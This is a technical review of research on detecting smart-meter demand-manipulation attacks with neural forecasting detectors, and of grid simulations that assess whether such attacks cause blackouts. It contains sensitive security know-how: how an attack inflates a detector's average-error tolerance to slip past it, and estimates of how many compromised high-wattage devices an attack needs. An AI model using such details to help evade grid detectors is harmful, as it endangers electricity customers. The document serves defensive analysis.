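The thresholds are so far apart because the errors are very uneven. In the validation months, 80% of the MLP's errors were smaller than the average error, while 1% were more than 11 times the average. In most minutes, consumption probably changes little from the minute before, and the network predicts it almost exactly. When someone turns on an oven, the error is many times the average. An attacker who turns on a water heater causes the same kind of jump, so a detector with a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms from the household's own appliances may also miss the attack.

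Grading longer periods, instead of treating each flagged minute as an alarm, can reduce the number of alarms. In *Detection of Demand Manipulation Attacks on a Power Grid*, Madabhushi and Dewri (2021) graded each 24-hour period by its share of flagged minutes and rated anything up to 25% as low. With the threshold at the 80th percentile, a clean home would stay in that lowest grade. But a grade based on a whole day rises slowly, and an attack on the grid may take only minutes.

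### What each network misses

The 2022 study shows its rates as colours on a plot. Madabhushi and Dewri gave numbers in their later over-generalisation study, which used the same house, chosen thresholds and kind of attack. They had trained the LSTM for longer by then, so the LSTM's figures may not match the earlier plot. The last two columns below cover attacks that add less than 20 kW to demand in more than 70% of the minutes.

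| Network | Threshold | Attacks it mostly misses | Detection rate, small frequent additions | False alarm rate, same attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.92 | Any size, in more than 70% of minutes | 28% | 85% |
| LSTM | 0.74 | 20 kW or more in over 30% of minutes, and small additions in over 50% | 50% | 52% |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.92 | Less than 30 kW in more than 70% of minutes | 61% | 36% |

All three detect sudden jumps and drops well but have trouble with small additions to most minutes. Madabhushi and Dewri suggest that this is because the networks adapt to the additions.

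Oddly, the MLP flagged a far larger share of normal minutes than of attacked ones. A crude illustrative model, not part of the study, accounts for most of this. Suppose the network predicts that the next reading will equal the last one, and that an attacker has raised a random share p of the minutes. An attacked minute then stands out only if the minute before it was normal, which has probability 1 − p. A normal minute looks like a sudden drop if the minute before it was attacked, which has probability p.

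For attacks on more than 70% of the minutes, this model gives an average false alarm rate of 85%, excluding the 100% profiles, which have no normal minutes. This matches the measured rate. The model's average detection rate is 12.5%, compared with the measured 28%, so the real MLP does better than repeating the last reading. The model also fits the 2022 study's observations that the MLP's two rates changed roughly linearly with the share of attacked minutes, whatever the size of the addition, and that its prediction errors were smallest when that share was very low or very high.

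The results for the LSTM are harder to interpret. Madabhushi and Dewri write that it consistently detected additions of 6 kW at any frequency, but that its detection was worst for small additions, such as 5 kW, to more than half the minutes. Both statements can be true only if detection changes abruptly between 5 and 6 kW, a change they do not explain. The LSTM's errors also grew quickly when the additions were large, which should have made large attacks easy to detect, but the average error in the denominator of the score grows too.

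To judge whether the missed detections matter, Madabhushi and Dewri divided 30 MW, a figure from an earlier study of grid attacks, among homes. An attacker would need to add 10 kW in each of 3,000 homes, 5 kW in 6,000, or 0.3 kW in 100,000. They conclude that each network at its chosen threshold would miss some version of such an attack. Even if the CNN-LSTM's threshold were lowered to the 70th percentile, they think additions of 1 to 5 kW could still go undetected. They did not test the version with 100,000 homes, because their smallest addition was 1 kW.

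### How an attack raises the detector's tolerance

The score has a weakness of its own, separate from the networks. The argument here is reasoning from the formula and not a finding of the 2022 study. The detector flags a minute when

|predicted − observed| > threshold × (average error so far)

The right-hand side is the tolerance in kilowatts, and it grows when an attack causes large errors.

Suppose the average error on clean data is 0.08 kW. With a threshold of 0.92, the detector flags deviations above 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.07 kW. Now suppose half the minutes carry errors of 5 kW. The average rises to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 2.54 kW, and the detector flags only deviations above 2.3 kW. The tolerance is about 30 times what it was, even though the threshold is still 0.92. The detector still flags the 5 kW errors, but it no longer flags an error of 2 kW, which was far above the original limit.

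Thresholds above 1 lead to a worse result. If a share p of the minutes carry an error of size E, and E is much larger than the normal error, the average is close to p × E. The score of an attacked minute is then close to

E / (p × E) = 1 / p

The size of the attack cancels out, so at a threshold of 2.14 the detector stops flagging these errors once they occur in more than 1/2.14 = 47% of the minutes, whether they are 5 kW or 100 kW. At 21.8, the threshold that gives a tolerable 1.4 false alarms a day, the limit is 4.6% of the minutes. Even the rarest attacks among the 2,000 profiles affect 5% of the minutes. If the average covers only the attacked year, even a network that never followed the attack would miss nearly all of them at that threshold.

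A threshold below 1 avoids this, because 1/p is never less than 1. This may be partly why Madabhushi and Dewri chose thresholds below 1 (0.92 and 0.74) despite the false alarms these cause.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this effect occurred. At 0.92, the CNN-LSTM flags 20% of clean validation minutes by construction. But according to figures in Madabhushi and Dewri's later study, it flagged only 5.9% of the minutes without an attack, averaged over all the attack profiles. An inflated average error would produce such a drop, although differences between the validation months and the test year may have contributed. A false alarm rate measured during attacks can therefore understate how often a detector would raise false alarms on an ordinary day.

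How fast the tolerance rises depends on how much clean history the average already contains. With the same threshold of 0.92, a normal error of 0.08 kW and an attack that causes a 5 kW error every minute, the smallest deviation the detector flags would be:

| Clean history | Before the attack | After two hours | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.07 kW | 0.42 kW | 4.3 kW |
| One week | 0.07 kW | 0.13 kW | 3.1 kW |
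| One year | 0.07 kW | 0.07 kW | 0.24 kW |

A detector that has run for a year would barely react to a two-hour attack. The attack profiles spread their additions over all of 2009, which is a much harder case. Some of the misses in the experiment may therefore not occur in a detector with a long clean record.

The formula made more sense in its original setting. Janetzko, Stoffel and colleagues used an early version in *Anomaly Detection for Visual Analytics of Power Consumption Data* to help building administrators find faulty or wasteful equipment, with an expert checking the results. Some buildings are hard to predict and always produce large errors, and dividing by the average error keeps them from looking abnormal every day. They averaged over the entire series, including readings later than the one being scored, which is possible with past data but not in live detection. Faulty equipment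 can also inflate the average, whereas an attacker can do so deliberately to avoid detection.

The simplest remedy is to calculate the average error once, on clean data, and keep it fixed. A threshold of 0.92 would then always correspond to 0.07 kW, and 21.8 to 1.7 kW. As long as the network's predictions did not shift to match the attack, the higher threshold would flag a 5 kW addition however often it occurred, with 1.4 false alarms a day. Madabhushi and Dewri did not test this variant, so these figures are only what the formula implies.

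A fixed average goes out of date when the household buys an electric car or changes its heating. Someone then has to recalculate it and decide which recent data are clean. Madabhushi and Dewri had already noted in 2021 that thresholds based on the mean or spread of past data adapt to attacks. They proposed a threshold that learns only from minutes whose scores stayed below it. This excludes detected attacks, but undetected ones still count as normal. They also still calculated the score by dividing by the average of all past errors.

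Fixing the average cannot help if the network's predictions follow the attack. In that case the network has to change, for instance through retraining.

### How the design affects the conclusion

Most of the simulated additions are larger than a home could draw. Madabhushi and Dewri went up to 100 kW to see how the networks would respond, though they acknowledge that a single household is unlikely to reach that level. In their later study, they put an electric water heater at 4.5 kW and an electric car at 7 kW, and used 4 to 13 kW as the range for switching on a high-wattage device. Only 260 of the 2,000 profiles, or 13%, have additions of 13 kW or less.

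Unrealistically large additions affect the results of some networks more than others. The MLP's misses hardly depend on the size of the addition, so they remain a concern at realistic sizes. The LSTM's failures against large additions have little practical importance. The unrealistic profiles raise the CNN-LSTM's average detection rate the most. It is 96% over all profiles but only 61% when the attack adds less than 20 kW to most of the minutes, and the second figure is more useful to a defender.

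The 2022 results also come from a single home. Madabhushi and Dewri later applied the same method to a house in Mexico and to a Norwegian household with hourly readings, using networks trained on the French data. The MLP's average detection rate was 55% in France, 56% in Mexico and 54% in Norway, and the CNN-LSTM's was 96% to 97% in all three. The ranking of the networks therefore does not seem specific to the French house.

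That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because an addition of 50 kW far exceeds a household's normal use. The average rates therefore depend mainly on the pattern of the attack, which was the same in all three homes. A household's own habits could hide only small additions, and those habits differ from home to home. The number of false alarms would also differ, so a threshold taken from the French house might flag far more or far fewer than 288 minutes a day in a home with different appliances.

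The attacks are random and not adjusted to the detector, so they show what an attacker can achieve without knowing anything about it. An attacker who knew more should do at least as well. Madabhushi and Dewri (2021) simulated an attacker who knew the detector's score and threshold and added only as much load as it would accept. They selected ten such attacks on 114 apartments, each lasting two weeks. The totals they report work out to averages of 0.5 to 4.1 kW per apartment, all without an alarm from the assumed detector. That detector predicted consumption with a simple weighted average, so the amounts do not carry over to the neural networks. With a more capable attacker, it would probably still be true that some attacks get through, but the detection rates measured with random attacks would probably not hold.

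Random timing also makes the profiles unlike a real attack. When an attack affects 80% of the minutes, the extra load stays on for an average of five minutes at a time, and at 95% for 20 minutes. Someone who switched on water heaters for two hours would cause one jump, a long plateau and one drop. The extra load regularly lasts longer than the networks' 60-minute input only in the 100% profiles, where it stays on all year. The constant switching gives the detector many more jumps to catch than a two-hour attack would, but it also creates false alarms each time consumption returns to normal. The 2022 rates are therefore a poor estimate for a sustained attack of a few hours, and could be too high or too low.

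Madabhushi and Dewri judge an attack on thousands of homes by how well a detector performs in one. A utility might detect more by comparing results across homes, which the study did not test. With the threshold at the 80th percentile, detectors in 3,000 homes that were not under attack would flag about 600 of them in an average minute. If an attacker switched on a large device in every home at once, nearly all 3,000 detectors should flag that first minute, before the networks adapted. The utility could notice the jump from 600 to almost 3,000 even if each detector then missed the rest of the attack. A staggered start would weaken the signal, but demand would also rise more slowly, giving power plants more time to respond.

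## Household experiments: retraining models to adapt less to an attack

In their 2025 study, Madabhushi and Dewri changed the networks instead of the threshold. They retrained the MLP, LSTM and CNN-LSTM on data with false surges so they would keep predicting normal consumption when the readings jumped. In the main test, the MLP's detection rate rose from 55% to 99%. It is much less clear how the retrained MLP behaves on a day without an attack.

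### How far the predictions follow

In one example, an attack adds 12 kW to the French house's consumption from 3 to 6 a.m. The original MLP's predictions rise quickly, fluctuate for a while and then settle near the new level. The error almost vanishes, and the detector does not flag the attack.

To measure this over-generalisation, Madabhushi and Dewri added between 1 and 50 kW to the input data and compared the highest predictions:

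| Network | Highest prediction, original | Highest prediction, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 50 kW | Under 5 kW |
| LSTM | About 14 kW | Under 5 kW |
| CNN-LSTM | About 8 kW | About 8 kW |

No ordinary household draws 50 kW, so the MLP cannot have learned that level from its training data. It probably learned that power draw changes little from one minute to the next, a rule that works at any level.

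Madabhushi and Dewri attribute the CNN-LSTM's low ceiling to the translation invariance of convolutional networks. That term usually means that a network recognises a pattern wherever it occurs in the input. It concerns a surge's timing, not its height, so it doesn't explain why the predictions level off at 8 kW. Another possible reason is that a standard LSTM unit has a bounded output, which would fit the fact that both networks with LSTM units level off while the original MLP does not.

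Much larger models have the same problem. Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, tested TimesFM, a forecasting model pre-trained on many kinds of time series, on recordings from a water-treatment plant without training it further on the plant's data. The prediction error rose sharply when an anomaly began and ended, but was close to zero in between. The F1 score was also close to zero, even with the threshold that gave the best score on the test data. A much simpler method that fits one fixed description of normal operation scored 0.83 on the same benchmark. A lasting anomaly stays far from that description because the description doesn't change, whereas TimesFM adapts as soon as the anomaly fills its input window.

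*Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) formally explains why this happens in pre-trained models. If an anomaly resembles something in the model's large training set, the model can forecast it accurately, so the forecast error is no longer a reliable anomaly score. The MLP shows that a network can also follow an anomaly unlike anything in its training data.

*RATFM* (2025) describes false alarms similar to those the household networks raised after an attack. A forecasting model correctly detected an anomaly but then flagged the normal readings after it, because the anomaly was still in its input.

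### Training with one false reading

Ordinary adversarial training alters every input slightly, in the direction that increases the model's error, and trains the model to give the correct output anyway. Madabhushi and Dewri changed this procedure in several ways:

1. They altered only the last of the 60 readings, which has the most influence on the prediction.
2. They changed it by a random amount between 4 and 13 kW, about what a high-wattage device draws.
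3. They chose the direction that reduces the model's error.
4. They did this in 5% of the training examples and kept the true next reading as the target.
5. They replaced the mean squared error with the sum of squared errors.

With FGSM, the single-step method, the altered reading is

x′ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ − ε · sign(∇L)

where L is the error in predicting the next reading, ∇L here is its gradient with respect to the last reading, and ε is the random amount. Any negative result becomes zero.

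Suppose the last reading is 1.5 kW, the next is 1.6 kW and the network predicts 1.4 kW. The prediction is too low, and raising the last reading would raise the prediction, so the method adds ε to that reading. If ε is 9 kW, the network receives a last reading of 10.5 kW but still has to predict 1.6 kW. A network that mostly copies the last reading would be off by almost 9 kW. Because training squares the errors, this error would count almost 2,000 times as much as the original error of 0.2 kW. To reduce such errors, the network has to react less to a high last reading.

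The reversed direction probably matters less than it seems. In this example, an increase of about 0.2 kW would have corrected the prediction, but adding 9 kW overshoots and makes the error much larger. If the network had predicted 1.8 kW, the method would have subtracted 9 kW and set the reading to zero. The sign of a small initial error determines whether the network trains on a surge or a drop. If the network's errors are equally common in both directions, only about half of the altered examples contain a surge.

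Switching from the mean to the sum of squared errors probably had little effect either. Madabhushi and Dewri chose the sum to give the altered examples more weight, but it is the mean multiplied by the number of examples, so it increases the weight of normal and altered examples equally. Adam, the optimiser they name for the original networks, also largely cancels out such a change of scale. The altered examples already carry a lot of weight because their errors are large.

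The training examples also differ from a long attack, because each altered example has one false reading and 59 normal ones, while an hour into the 12 kW attack all 60 readings are high. A network could have learned to ignore the last reading and rely on the one before it, and still followed the attack. The retrained MLP did not do this, but the training method does not rule it out.

### Results by network

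Madabhushi and Dewri tested the retrained networks on random attack profiles with the same range of sizes and frequencies as before. They also used the basic iterative method (BIM) and PGD to create the training examples. The table gives averages for the French house. "Small, frequent" means additions of less than 20 kW in more than 70% of the minutes.

| Network and training | Detection, all attacks | False alarms, all attacks | Detection, small frequent | False alarms, small frequent |
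|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, original | 55% | 48% | 28% | 85% |
| MLP, FGSM | 99% | 5% | 89% | 3% |
| MLP, BIM | 99% | 5% | 89% | 3% |
| MLP, PGD | 99% | 5% | 90% | 2% |
| LSTM, original | 51% | 44% | 50% | 52% |
| LSTM, FGSM | 95% | 12% | 94% | 5% |
| LSTM, BIM | 45% | 19% | 93% | 4% |
| LSTM, PGD | 56% | 39% | 69% | 50% |
| CNN-LSTM, original | 96% | 6% | 61% | 36% |
| CNN-LSTM, FGSM | 96% | 5% | 63% | 41% |
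| CNN-LSTM, BIM | 96% | 5% | 63% | 41% |
| CNN-LSTM, PGD | 96% | 5% | 66% | 36% |

Madabhushi and Dewri give the retrained MLP's false alarm rate for small, frequent additions as 30% in their summary of findings, but about 3% in their detailed results. The lower figure is more plausible because the MLP's average over all attacks is 5%, and 30% looks like a misplaced decimal point.

The MLP improved about equally with all three methods, but the LSTM improved reliably only with FGSM. After BIM training, the LSTM detected small additions well but missed many large ones, which are the easiest to see on a plot. After PGD training, it had trouble whenever normal and attacked minutes were mixed. The CNN-LSTM hardly changed. Its predictions followed large attacks less to begin with, and retraining did not lower its highest prediction.

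The results were similar in the other two homes. The retrained MLP detected at least 99% of the attacked minutes in both the Mexican and the Norwegian household, with false alarm rates of about 8% and 5%. Madabhushi and Dewri found no statistically significant difference between the three data sets, but this is weak evidence that the homes are alike. Their test pooled twelve versions of the networks, whose performance ranged from near chance to almost perfect, and that variation would have hidden a difference of a few percentage points between homes.

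Madabhushi and Dewri also tried a simpler method that uses no gradients. They added a random 4 to 13 kW to the last reading in 5% of the training examples. The MLP improved nearly as much as with the gradient methods, which makes sense if the gradient does little more than determine whether the attack is a surge or a drop. The LSTM improved less than with FGSM and could still miss an extra 100 kW when it was added to about 80% of the minutes. The CNN-LSTM got worse.

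The gradient calculations therefore seem largely unnecessary for an MLP. The MLP is also the smallest of the three networks, using 0.067 MB of memory compared with 12 MB for the CNN-LSTM, so it would be easier to run inside a meter.

An even simpler remedy would be to cap the predictions. Madabhushi and Dewri had suggested this in their comparison of five networks but did not include it in the 2025 tests. With a cap of 5 kW, the original MLP could no longer follow a 12 kW attack. A cap would not help against an addition of 3 kW, and the network would still predict up to 5 kW for a while after an attack ended. Without a test of capped predictions, it is hard to know how much of the improvement requires retraining.

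### Ramps

In the ramp tests, the added load grew in steps to its full size during each unbroken stretch of attacked minutes. In the French house, the retrained MLP detected 80% to 81% of the attacked minutes, compared with 99% when the added load was steady. The original CNN-LSTM detected 80%. The LSTM retrained with FGSM detected 86% but had a false alarm rate of 14.5%.

Detection fell mainly when the attack affected most of the minutes. Madabhushi and Dewri report the loss for four combinations of network and household. For the PGD-trained MLP in the Mexican home, the detection rate for ramps was 2 percentage points lower than for steady additions when up to 30% of the minutes were under attack, and 33 points lower when 80% or more were. When few minutes are attacked, most stretches last a single minute because the timing is random, so the added load reaches its full size at once. The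 average detection rate of 80% therefore includes many attacks with no real ramp.

Madabhushi and Dewri attribute the lower detection rate to the smaller steps, which are harder to distinguish from normal fluctuations. The scoring formula could produce a similar drop even if the network did not adapt. Suppose 80% of the minutes are under attack, in five-minute ramps of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 kW, and the network's prediction stays at the normal level. The average error is about 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 kW, so with a threshold of 0.92 the detector flags only errors above 0.92 × 4.8 ≈ 4.4 kW. It misses the first two minutes of every ramp and detects 60% of the attacked minutes. If the same network faced a steady 10 kW attack, the cutoff would be 7.4 kW and the detector would flag every attacked minute.

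In this example, the detector misses the minutes in which the attack has the least effect. If an operator needs only one alarm per attack, a detection rate that counts every minute equally overstates the loss. But the first alarm may come late in a slow ramp. These tests do not show how late, because they measure the share of minutes flagged and not the time to the first alarm.

### A less favourable test over time

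The main results come from networks trained on 2007 and 2008 and tested on 2009. Madabhushi and Dewri also trained eleven versions of each network on successive three-month periods and tested each version on the following month. For this test they report precision, the share of flagged minutes that were under attack:

| Network | Original | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
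| LSTM | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The MLP's precision with FGSM rose in all eleven periods. This follows from the reported p-value of 0.00098, which is the smallest that the two-sided test can produce with eleven pairs.

But 0.60 is a poor result. The attack profiles affect 52.5% of the minutes on average, so a detector that flagged minutes at random would have an average precision of about 0.525 if the test used the same mix of profiles. The original MLP did slightly worse than that, and the retrained one only slightly better. In the main test, the FGSM-trained MLP had a precision of 0.85.

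Shorter training periods may explain part of the difference, since a network trained only on summer data has to predict autumn consumption. Precision alone doesn't show whether the MLP missed more attacks or raised more false alarms. Either way, the main results seem to depend on having nearly two years of training data, which a utility would not have for a new customer.

After BIM training, the LSTM had a precision of only 0.59 in the main test but 0.75 here, nearly as high as with FGSM training. The poor result in the main test may therefore reflect one unlucky training run rather than a general weakness of BIM. Repeated runs on the same data would help settle this.

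The original CNN-LSTM, without retraining, had the best precision in this test. A utility that can run the larger network might be better off using it than retraining an MLP. The main argument for retraining is the MLP's much better result on small, frequent additions, but that result comes from the more favourable test.

### Forecasting on an ordinary day

A detector can do well on these attack profiles without being able to forecast. For example, a network could ignore its input and always predict 1 kW in a home whose consumption varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 kW. If an attacker adds 20 kW in half of the minutes, the error is about 20 kW in those minutes and at most 0.5 kW in the others, averaging about 10 kW. Attacked minutes then score about 2 and normal minutes less than 0.05, so a threshold of 0.92 catches every attacked minute and raises no false alarms.

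On a day without an attack, the same network's average error is 0.25 kW. The detector flags every minute with an error above 0.23 kW, which is more than half the minutes that day.

This example is extreme, and the retrained MLP is unlikely to be as bad. It could still have a milder form of the problem, because the 2025 study reports neither the forecast error nor the false alarm rate on data without attacks. The reported 5% false alarm rate comes from normal minutes in a year that also contains attacks, which inflate the average error. Some of the improvement over the original MLP is probably real, because a network that does not follow the attack will not over-predict when the attack ends.

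The study reports that retraining with FGSM reduced the MLP's root mean squared error on attack data from 20.4 to 0.91 and the LSTM's from 8.0 to 1.2, while the CNN-LSTM's stayed at 0.33. These figures make sense only if the errors are measured against what the household would have used without the attack, because a network that predicts less than 5 kW cannot come within about 1 kW of readings that an attacker has raised by tens of kilowatts. The retrained MLP's error was nearly three times the CNN-LSTM's, which suggests that the MLP followed the household's normal changes less closely.

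Madabhushi and Dewri set the original thresholds from scores on clean data, and for the MLP, 0.92 was the 80th percentile. Retraining changes the distribution of scores, so 0.92 may now be at a different percentile. A utility would have to run the retrained network on clean data and recalculate the percentiles to know how many alarms to expect on an ordinary day.

There are good reasons to expect some loss of accuracy. Madabhushi and Dewri warned before the 2025 study that anyone who limits generalisation must check the effect on predictions for normal data. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) cites studies in which adversarial training made solar and wind power forecasts more robust but less accurate. *SCAN* (2026) describes a similar problem in reconstruction detectors, which raise false alarms when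 they generalise too little to rebuild complicated normal patterns.

### Real surges and informed attackers

All three retrained networks tended to predict too little power use, and Madabhushi and Dewri warn that this could cause false alarms when customers really do use more. Charging an electric car at 7 kW or running a water heater at 4.5 kW falls within the range that the networks learned to give less weight to.

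Suppose a home that normally uses 1 kW charges a car at 7 kW for four hours every night. The meter shows 8 kW, but the retrained MLP predicts less than 5 kW, so the error stays above 3 kW for all 240 minutes. Charging takes up a sixth of the day, so if other errors are small, each of those minutes scores about 6, far above the threshold of 0.92. The original MLP would have raised alarms when charging started and stopped, but adapted in between.

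Training on examples of car charging would reduce these false alarms, but the network would then also accept an attack that switches on the charger. The meter shows the same 7 kW whether the owner or an attacker started the charger. To distinguish the two cases, a detector would need other information, such as the owner's charging schedule or the number of chargers across the area that started in the same minute.

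Madabhushi and Dewri also did not test an adaptive attacker who knew about the retraining. They used FGSM, BIM and PGD only to create training examples, and the test attacks were again random additions. The 99% detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the retrained networks would detect an attack designed against them.

Madabhushi and Dewri acknowledge that attacks remain hard to detect when they add a small amount to most minutes or ramp up slowly. They suggest that future models measure the total increase over a longer period, even when each step is small. A running total of prediction errors, like the one Urbina and colleagues used, would not be enough for a network whose predictions follow the attack, because its errors are close to zero. The detector would have to compare consumption with something a recent attack cannot change, such as the same household's use at that hour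 in earlier weeks.

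## Grid simulations: whether an undetected demand attack causes harm

The household experiments measure whether a detector flags an attack, but not what the attack does to the grid. To judge the harm, Madabhushi and Dewri assumed in 2022 that an extra 30 MW would disrupt a power grid. They took the figure from a simulation, but that simulation actually added about 90 MW to a model grid with only 315 MW of demand. On a real grid, 30 MW is a very small disturbance.

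### Why the size of the grid matters

The generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed determines the frequency, which is 60 Hz in North America. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic controls then raise the generators' output within seconds. If the frequency still falls too far, relays protect the generators from damage by disconnecting them, which makes the shortage worse.

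The heavy rotating parts of the generators store energy, and this inertia slows the fall. A standard approximation for the first moments, before any control responds, is

fall in Hz per second ≈ 60 × s / (2H)

Here, s is the rise in demand as a share of the generators' total capacity, and H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds the stored energy could sustain full output. If H is 5 seconds, a 30% rise lowers the frequency by 1.8 Hz per second, while a 0.04% rise lowers it by about 0.002 Hz per second. A rise of the same number of megawatts can therefore shut down a small grid but barely affect a large one.

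### Where the 30 MW comes from

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated attacks that manipulate demand through internet-connected appliances. To study grid frequency, it used a standard model with nine buses and three generators. The model is a rough simplification of the western North American grid, where actual demand is hundreds of times larger.

Soltan and colleagues added 30 MW to each of the model's three loads, which raised total demand by just under 30%. The frequency fell below 58.2 Hz, the relays disconnected the generators, and the model grid shut down in less than ten seconds. When the researchers added 23 MW to each load instead, the outcome depended on how much inertia the generators had.

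Madabhushi and Dewri seem to have mistaken the 30 MW at one load for the size of the whole attack. They also cite a requirement of 300 devices per megawatt, which in *BlackIoT* means 300 devices of 1 kW for each megawatt of the grid's total demand. A grid with a total demand of 315 MW would therefore require about 94,500 devices, or 94.5 MW, which is consistent with an attack of roughly 90 MW.

Madabhushi and Dewri suggest that 6,000 to 9,000 devices of 1 to 5 kW would be enough to attack homes monitored by the CNN-LSTM. The 9,000 figure is wrong even for 30 MW, because 9,000 devices at 1 kW draw only 9 MW. It may come from multiplying 30 MW by 300 devices per megawatt.

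| Extra load per home | Homes needed for 30 MW | Homes needed for 90 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 5 kW | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| 1 kW | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| 0.3 kW | 100,000 | 300,000 |

The 2025 study contains a larger error. Madabhushi and Dewri write that an attacker with 600,000 smart thermostats, each controlling two 1 kW air conditioners, could manipulate up to 35 GW. The correct figure is 1.2 GW. Soltan and colleagues give 35 GW as the total for all 17.5 million North American homes estimated to have a smart thermostat in 2018.

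The 600,000 figure is the size of the Mirai botnet, a network of compromised devices such as cameras and routers that attackers used to overload servers. Those devices draw little power and did not have to be in the same region, whereas a demand attack needs high-wattage devices on one grid. Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it much harder to compromise enough devices.

### Would a 1% rise cause a cascade?

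The most alarming result in *BlackIoT* is a cascade of line failures. When a line fails, its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload and fail. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise in demand, or 210 MW, led to 263 line failures and cut off 86% of demand. That rise is only seven times the 30 MW assumed in the household studies. If real grids were this fragile, the 30 MW assumption would be much less far-fetched.

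The same 1% rise caused one line failure and no outage in the model for summer 2004. A 10% rise caused only 11 line failures there, but these cut off 46% of demand. Soltan and colleagues suggest that the lines in the 2008 model may have been closer to their limits. They also describe the simulated cascades as a possible worst case, because the simulation did not fully include the controls that contain an initial failure.

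Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, were surprised that a 1% rise could cause a cascade. North American operators must run the grid so that it survives the loss of any one component, a rule known as the N-1 criterion. Peak demand in Texas is around 70 GW, so a 1% rise would be about 700 MW. Texas keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case nuclear units with that combined output fail together. Huang and colleagues think the Polish model did not meet the criterion.

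Soltan and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that extra demand sends power along different lines than the loss of a generator does, so a grid prepared for one may not be prepared for the other. Huang and colleagues agree that the flows differ. But if the extra demand is spread across the grid, they expect most flows to rise by no more than about 1%, which is unlikely to disconnect a line.

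The disagreement also depends on what happens to an overloaded line. According to Huang and colleagues, the Polish simulation removed any line whose flow exceeded its rated capacity. They consider this unrealistic, because operators may use overloaded lines in an emergency and protective relays wait before they act. In their own model, the waiting time is

T = 0.05 × 0.14 / ((I / 2L)^0.02 − 1) seconds

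where I is the current and L is the line's limit. A line at three times its limit disconnects after 0.9 seconds, and one at 2.2 times after 3.7 seconds. At or below twice its limit, a line never disconnects.

That may be too lenient. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and it can touch a tree and fail without any relay acting. Huang and colleagues also assumed that the lines already above their limits before the attack would stay in service. The true risk of a cascade probably lies between the two models' estimates, although the N-1 criterion is a good reason to doubt that a 1% rise would normally cause one.

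### What the protections absorb

Huang and colleagues also added under-frequency load shedding, which the nine-bus simulation in *BlackIoT* lacked. When the frequency falls to a set level, relays disconnect selected groups of customers but spare critical users such as hospitals. This reduces demand before the generators have to disconnect.

In their version of the nine-bus model, a 15% rise in demand caused a complete blackout when there was no load shedding. With load shedding, the relays disconnected 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz and another 10% at 58.9 Hz, the frequency stabilised, and all the generators and lines stayed in service.

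Huang and colleagues then simulated a real North American grid with more than 5,000 buses and about 82 GW of demand. They had to keep its name confidential. The number of homes in the table comes from a separate calculation that assumes each home uses an extra 5 kW.

| Rise in demand | Extra power | Homes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 823 MW | 165,000 | Frequency settles near 59.9 Hz and no protection acts |
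| 10% | 8,227 MW | 1.6 million | Relays disconnect 5% of demand, and no lines fail |
| 30% | 24,700 MW | 4.9 million | Relays disconnect 25% of demand, and parts of the grid run at different frequencies |

The 30 MW from the household studies would be 0.04% of demand on this grid, about 1/27 of the smallest rise in the table. The reserves and automatic controls could handle even that rise.

A sudden 30% fall in demand did not cause a blackout either. Relays disconnected a quarter of the generation, and the frequency returned to nearly 60 Hz. Because the generators disconnected at different moments, those still running could stabilise the grid.

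Load shedding in the larger attacks would still leave many customers without power, since 5% of demand on a grid of this size is about 4,000 MW and 25% is about 20,000 MW. After the 30% rise, the grid would also be more vulnerable to the next fault. Huang and colleagues simulated only the short period after each attack and assumed protections work as configured. They note that some past blackouts began when a misconfigured device failed to act.

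Later simulations support their result for attacks spread evenly across a grid. In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) tested such attacks on a 39-bus model of the New England grid with up to 500,000 devices, and only a few percent caused a blackout. However, they argue that an attacker with detailed knowledge of the grid would succeed more often and with fewer devices. The harm could therefore be greater than simulations of evenly spread attacks show.

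Operators can also increase the margin in advance. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, a follow-up to *BlackIoT*, describes algorithms that set generator output so that a demand attack does not immediately overload any line. Route Fifty (2019), a news site for state and local government, reported a test of this approach on the New England model. Operating costs rose by about 6%, and the grid could withstand a 9% rise in demand. Whether the protection justifies the cost depends on how likely such attacks are. The same article cites an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory who considered them unlikely but thought they could become more likely.

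### The nine-bus simulation in the 2025 study

In 2025, Madabhushi and Dewri simulated the effects of their household attacks on the grid by running three patterns of extra demand on the nine-bus model. They chose the low-inertia setting from *BlackIoT* as a worst case. They describe the increase as both 30 MW and 30% of demand, figures that agree only if they added 30 MW at each of the three loads.

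A single brief rise in demand disturbed the grid frequency, but it stayed between 58.2 and 61.2 Hz. The frequency also stabilised after repeated rises. When the extra demand stayed on, the frequency fell below 58.2 Hz and a generator failed. Madabhushi and Dewri conclude that it is crucial to detect high-frequency attacks, meaning those that affect a large share of the minutes.

The simulation only weakly supports that conclusion. Its description does not include load shedding. In Huang and colleagues' version of the model, load shedding prevented the loss of any generator after a 15% rise in demand. An attack of the same relative size on the 82 GW grid would also have to involve millions of homes.

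The household data have one reading per minute, while the grid simulator works in seconds, and Madabhushi and Dewri say only that they aligned the units. If they treated each minute as a second, their simulation shortened a one-minute household attack to one second. The model grid in *BlackIoT* shut down in less than ten seconds, so even a one-minute attack, which looks brief in the meter data, could be as dangerous to the grid's frequency as one that lasts for hours.

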